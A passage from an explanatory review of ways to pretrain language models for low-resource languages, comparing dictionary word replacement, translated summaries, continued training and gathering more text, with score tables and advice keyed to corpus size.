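4. They trained models on a mixture of 97.5% English, including the altered documents, and 2.5% unaltered text in the low-resource language.

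In a second version, they altered only the scientific pages, about 4.5% of the English text.

The altered text is not natural in either language. A German example begins "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture", with the wrong verb form and the wrong article for "lamb". Later in the recipe, "cinnamon" becomes *Zimtbaum*, a cinnamon tree. The researchers did not try to correct such errors, because they only wanted words from both languages to appear in the same contexts.

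The table shows average scores on the few tests available in each language.

| Language and model size | Target language only | With unaltered English | Words replaced throughout | Words replaced in science pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, 1.3 billion | 47.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Yorùbá, 1.3 billion | 38.2 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 38.7 |
| Igbo, 1.3 billion | 60.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Amharic, 1.3 billion | 44.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
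| Swahili, 345 million | 46.5 | 46.4 | 46.8 | 47.4 |
| Yorùbá, 345 million | 38.1 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 33.2 |
| Igbo, 345 million | 51.5 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Amharic, 345 million | 42.5 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 41.7 |

In the larger models, adding unaltered English raised the scores for Swahili, Yorùbá and Igbo by 0.7 to 1.8 points but lowered the Amharic score by 2.6. Amharic scored highest without English at both model sizes. Sedova and colleagues suggest that Amharic's script and its distance from English limit transfer.

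Word replacement then added little. In the larger models, the better of the two versions scored 1.6 points higher than the mixture with unaltered English in Swahili and 0.7 higher in Yorùbá, but 1.2 lower in Igbo and 0.5 lower in Amharic. With the better version, the smaller models improved in all four languages, but choosing the version after seeing the scores makes the method look more reliable than it is. The smaller Yorùbá model scored 39.7 with one version and 33.2 with the other. With a dictionary of about 675 words, much of that difference could be noise.

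The Yorùbá models were also trained on the same text many times. The larger models trained for about 100,000 steps of roughly a million tokens each, and the target language's 2.5% share of that is about 2.6 billion tokens. This comes to about 4 passes through the Swahili text but 27 through the Yorùbá text, which is more repetition than models could handle in the German experiments. The researchers had chosen the 2.5% share by testing German, for which they had 345 million tokens.

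Larger dictionaries gave steadier results. When the researchers limited German, French, Chinese and Hindi to about 340 million tokens each, replacing words throughout the English text with dictionary translations raised the average score by 0.7 to 1.2 points compared with training on unaltered English, but lowered the English score by 1.3 to 3.5 points. Altering only the scientific pages mostly avoided the loss in English. When they cut the German dictionary from about 48,000 entries to 24,000, the gain on science questions shrank, and it shrank further at 4,800, about the size of the Swahili dictionary. Wiktionary has more than 10,000 translation pairs for 69 languages and at least 1,000 for 186.

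These modest gains are consistent with the earlier experiment with invented facts, in which random word replacement also helped little. Coherent code-switched text might work better, but it is harder to produce.

### Translated text

Machine translation can turn English documents into text in almost any language that a translation system covers. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) translated only a one-sentence summary of each document. A language model wrote the summaries for a 100-billion-token collection of English pages, and a translation model that covers 200 languages translated them. The researchers put each translated summary in front of its English page. Summaries averaged 47 tokens and pages 1,038, so there was little to translate.

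They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English and one other language, with and without the summaries. They also trained models on the summaries as separate documents, to check whether attaching them to the English pages mattered.

| Language | Growth of the corpus | Average gain, in points | Effect of summaries as separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.2% | 0.8 | About the same |
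| Japanese | 6.5% | 8.5 | A smaller gain on two of three tests |
| Hindi | 10.8% | 1.1 | Worse than no summaries |
| Bengali | 22.4% | 0.5 | Worse than no summaries |
| Swahili | 9.6% | 1.7 | About the same |

English scores fell by 0.3 points on average. The Japanese gain is probably overstated, because the score of the model without summaries dropped on one of the three tests at the end of training. The researchers evaluated each model three times but trained only one model per condition, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

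The Swahili result probably has a different explanation from the Hindi and Bengali ones. The summaries added 10.8 billion tokens of Swahili, whereas Sedova and colleagues had only 672 million tokens of ordinary Swahili from *FineWeb2*, which Wang and colleagues also used. Although the two teams used different tokenizers, there must have been far more translated Swahili than Swahili written by people. With so little human-written text, almost any additional Swahili could help, whether or not it appears beside its English source.

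A model that learns Swahili mostly from machine-translated text could also adopt the translation system's mistakes, narrow vocabulary and English-like phrasing. This wouldn't be visible in the scores. The two Swahili tests, which ask for the likelier cause or effect and the better ending to a story, are themselves translated from English, and nobody asked Swahili speakers to judge the models' writing.

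Other teams have translated whole documents. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 model that was trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens of translated educational web pages and matched or beat multilingual models of similar size on tests in languages other than English. Urbizu and colleagues (2023) translated 3 billion tokens of Spanish into Basque and improved results on Basque tasks. Boughorbel and colleagues (2024) translated 2.2 million English stories into Arabic. They found that the translations introduced errors and cultural biases, and that correcting these took additional high-quality Arabic text.

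Translation also takes the most computation of the low-compute options. Wang and colleagues' summaries took 5,069 hours on a high-end graphics processor, though one set served all five languages. The translations took another 960 hours per language, and training each model took about 3,200 hours. The dictionary method needs almost no computation beyond training.

### Continued training of an existing model

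A team can also take a model trained mostly on English and train it further on text in the target language. Tamayo and colleagues did this with MrBERT, whose original corpus contained 26.7 billion tokens of Catalan, or 0.4%. They gave the model a new vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and trained it on another 47.4 billion tokens, half English and half Catalan. Its average on a set of Catalan tests rose from 84.3 to 85.5, with the largest gain, 2.9 points, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The new model has half as many parameters as the original because its smaller vocabulary needs fewer embeddings, so it takes fewer resources to run.

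The Spanish version gained only 0.3 points from 615 billion tokens, which suggests that continued training helps less if the original model already performs well in the language. Tamayo and colleagues also found that the Catalan model learned better when they started from the Spanish version, even though the Spanish and Catalan vocabularies shared only 32% of their tokens. A team working on a small language might therefore benefit from starting from a model already adapted to a related language.

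The gain can be much larger for a language that the original model handles poorly. Extra pretraining by Alabi and colleagues doubled multilingual BERT's score for finding names in Yorùbá. But the model can lose some of its English ability, as Mistral 7B did after further training on Ukrainian and English.

Continued training also has to concentrate on a few languages to work well. MaLA-500 received continued training in hundreds of languages at once, and models with about an eightieth of its parameters outperformed it in most of the languages that Chang and colleagues tested.

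### Finding more text

Sedova and colleagues directly measured how much more text helps. Besides the models with 345 million tokens of German, they trained one on enough German to fill the whole run without repetition, which would be about 300 times as much. Its average score was 45.3, compared with 35.7 for the model trained repeatedly on the small sample, 43.5 for the mixture with English and 44.5 for the mixture with replaced words. The corresponding French scores were 47.9, 36.7, 44.5 and 45.2.

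On these tests, adding English text closed most of the gap between models trained on a little German and models trained on a lot. But the tests mostly measure knowledge, and English text is a much poorer substitute when a model has to write idiomatic German. In Jeha and colleagues' Arabic experiments, extra Arabic likewise improved the larger models' predictions more than English did.

No low-resource language can get 300 times as much text, but many have more than the large web collections contain. Chang and colleagues combined several multilingual collections, some of which include sources specific to one language, and ended up with more text than *FineWeb2* for 106 of the languages that both cover. They attribute this partly to looking for such sources rather than relying only on language identification software. The Basque model that beat multilingual BERT was trained on about six times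 as much Basque text, though it also had a vocabulary built for Basque.

Gathering text takes people who know the language, and their time may be scarcer than computing power. But every later model can train on the text, while developers have to rebuild or adapt a resampled mixture or a set of translated summaries for each new training run.

### Choosing by the amount of text

A model trained only on the low-resource language will probably not write grammatical sentences if it has less than about 20 million tokens of text. Resampling can't do much either. Training on AfriqueLLM's 10.6 million tokens of Twi twenty times would come to 212 million tokens, or 0.2% of a 100-billion-token run. The best option is to continue training an existing model, preferably one that already covers a related language, while collecting more text.

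For languages with about 20 million to 1 billion tokens of text, such as Yorùbá, Igbo and Irish, a mostly English mixture is the best default for a model that has to answer questions. The low-resource language's share should be small enough that the model reads each text fewer than about 20 times. In a run of 100 billion tokens, that limits Yorùbá to about 2% of the mixture and Irish to about 13%. The Amharic results are a reason to also train a small model without English and compare the two. The small model may be enough for a spelling checker or a phone keyboard, which need grammar more than knowledge.

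Word replacement is worth trying in this range if the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries. Translated summaries need both a translation system that speakers of the language consider good and some human-written text to set the style.

When a language has several billion tokens of text, as Basque and Catalan do, it becomes practical to continue training an existing model on equal parts English and that language, and to give the model a new vocabulary. Training no longer has to repeat the text dozens of times. A team building a multilingual model from scratch can use mild resampling, such as τ = 1.43, to give these languages more weight with little loss in English performance.
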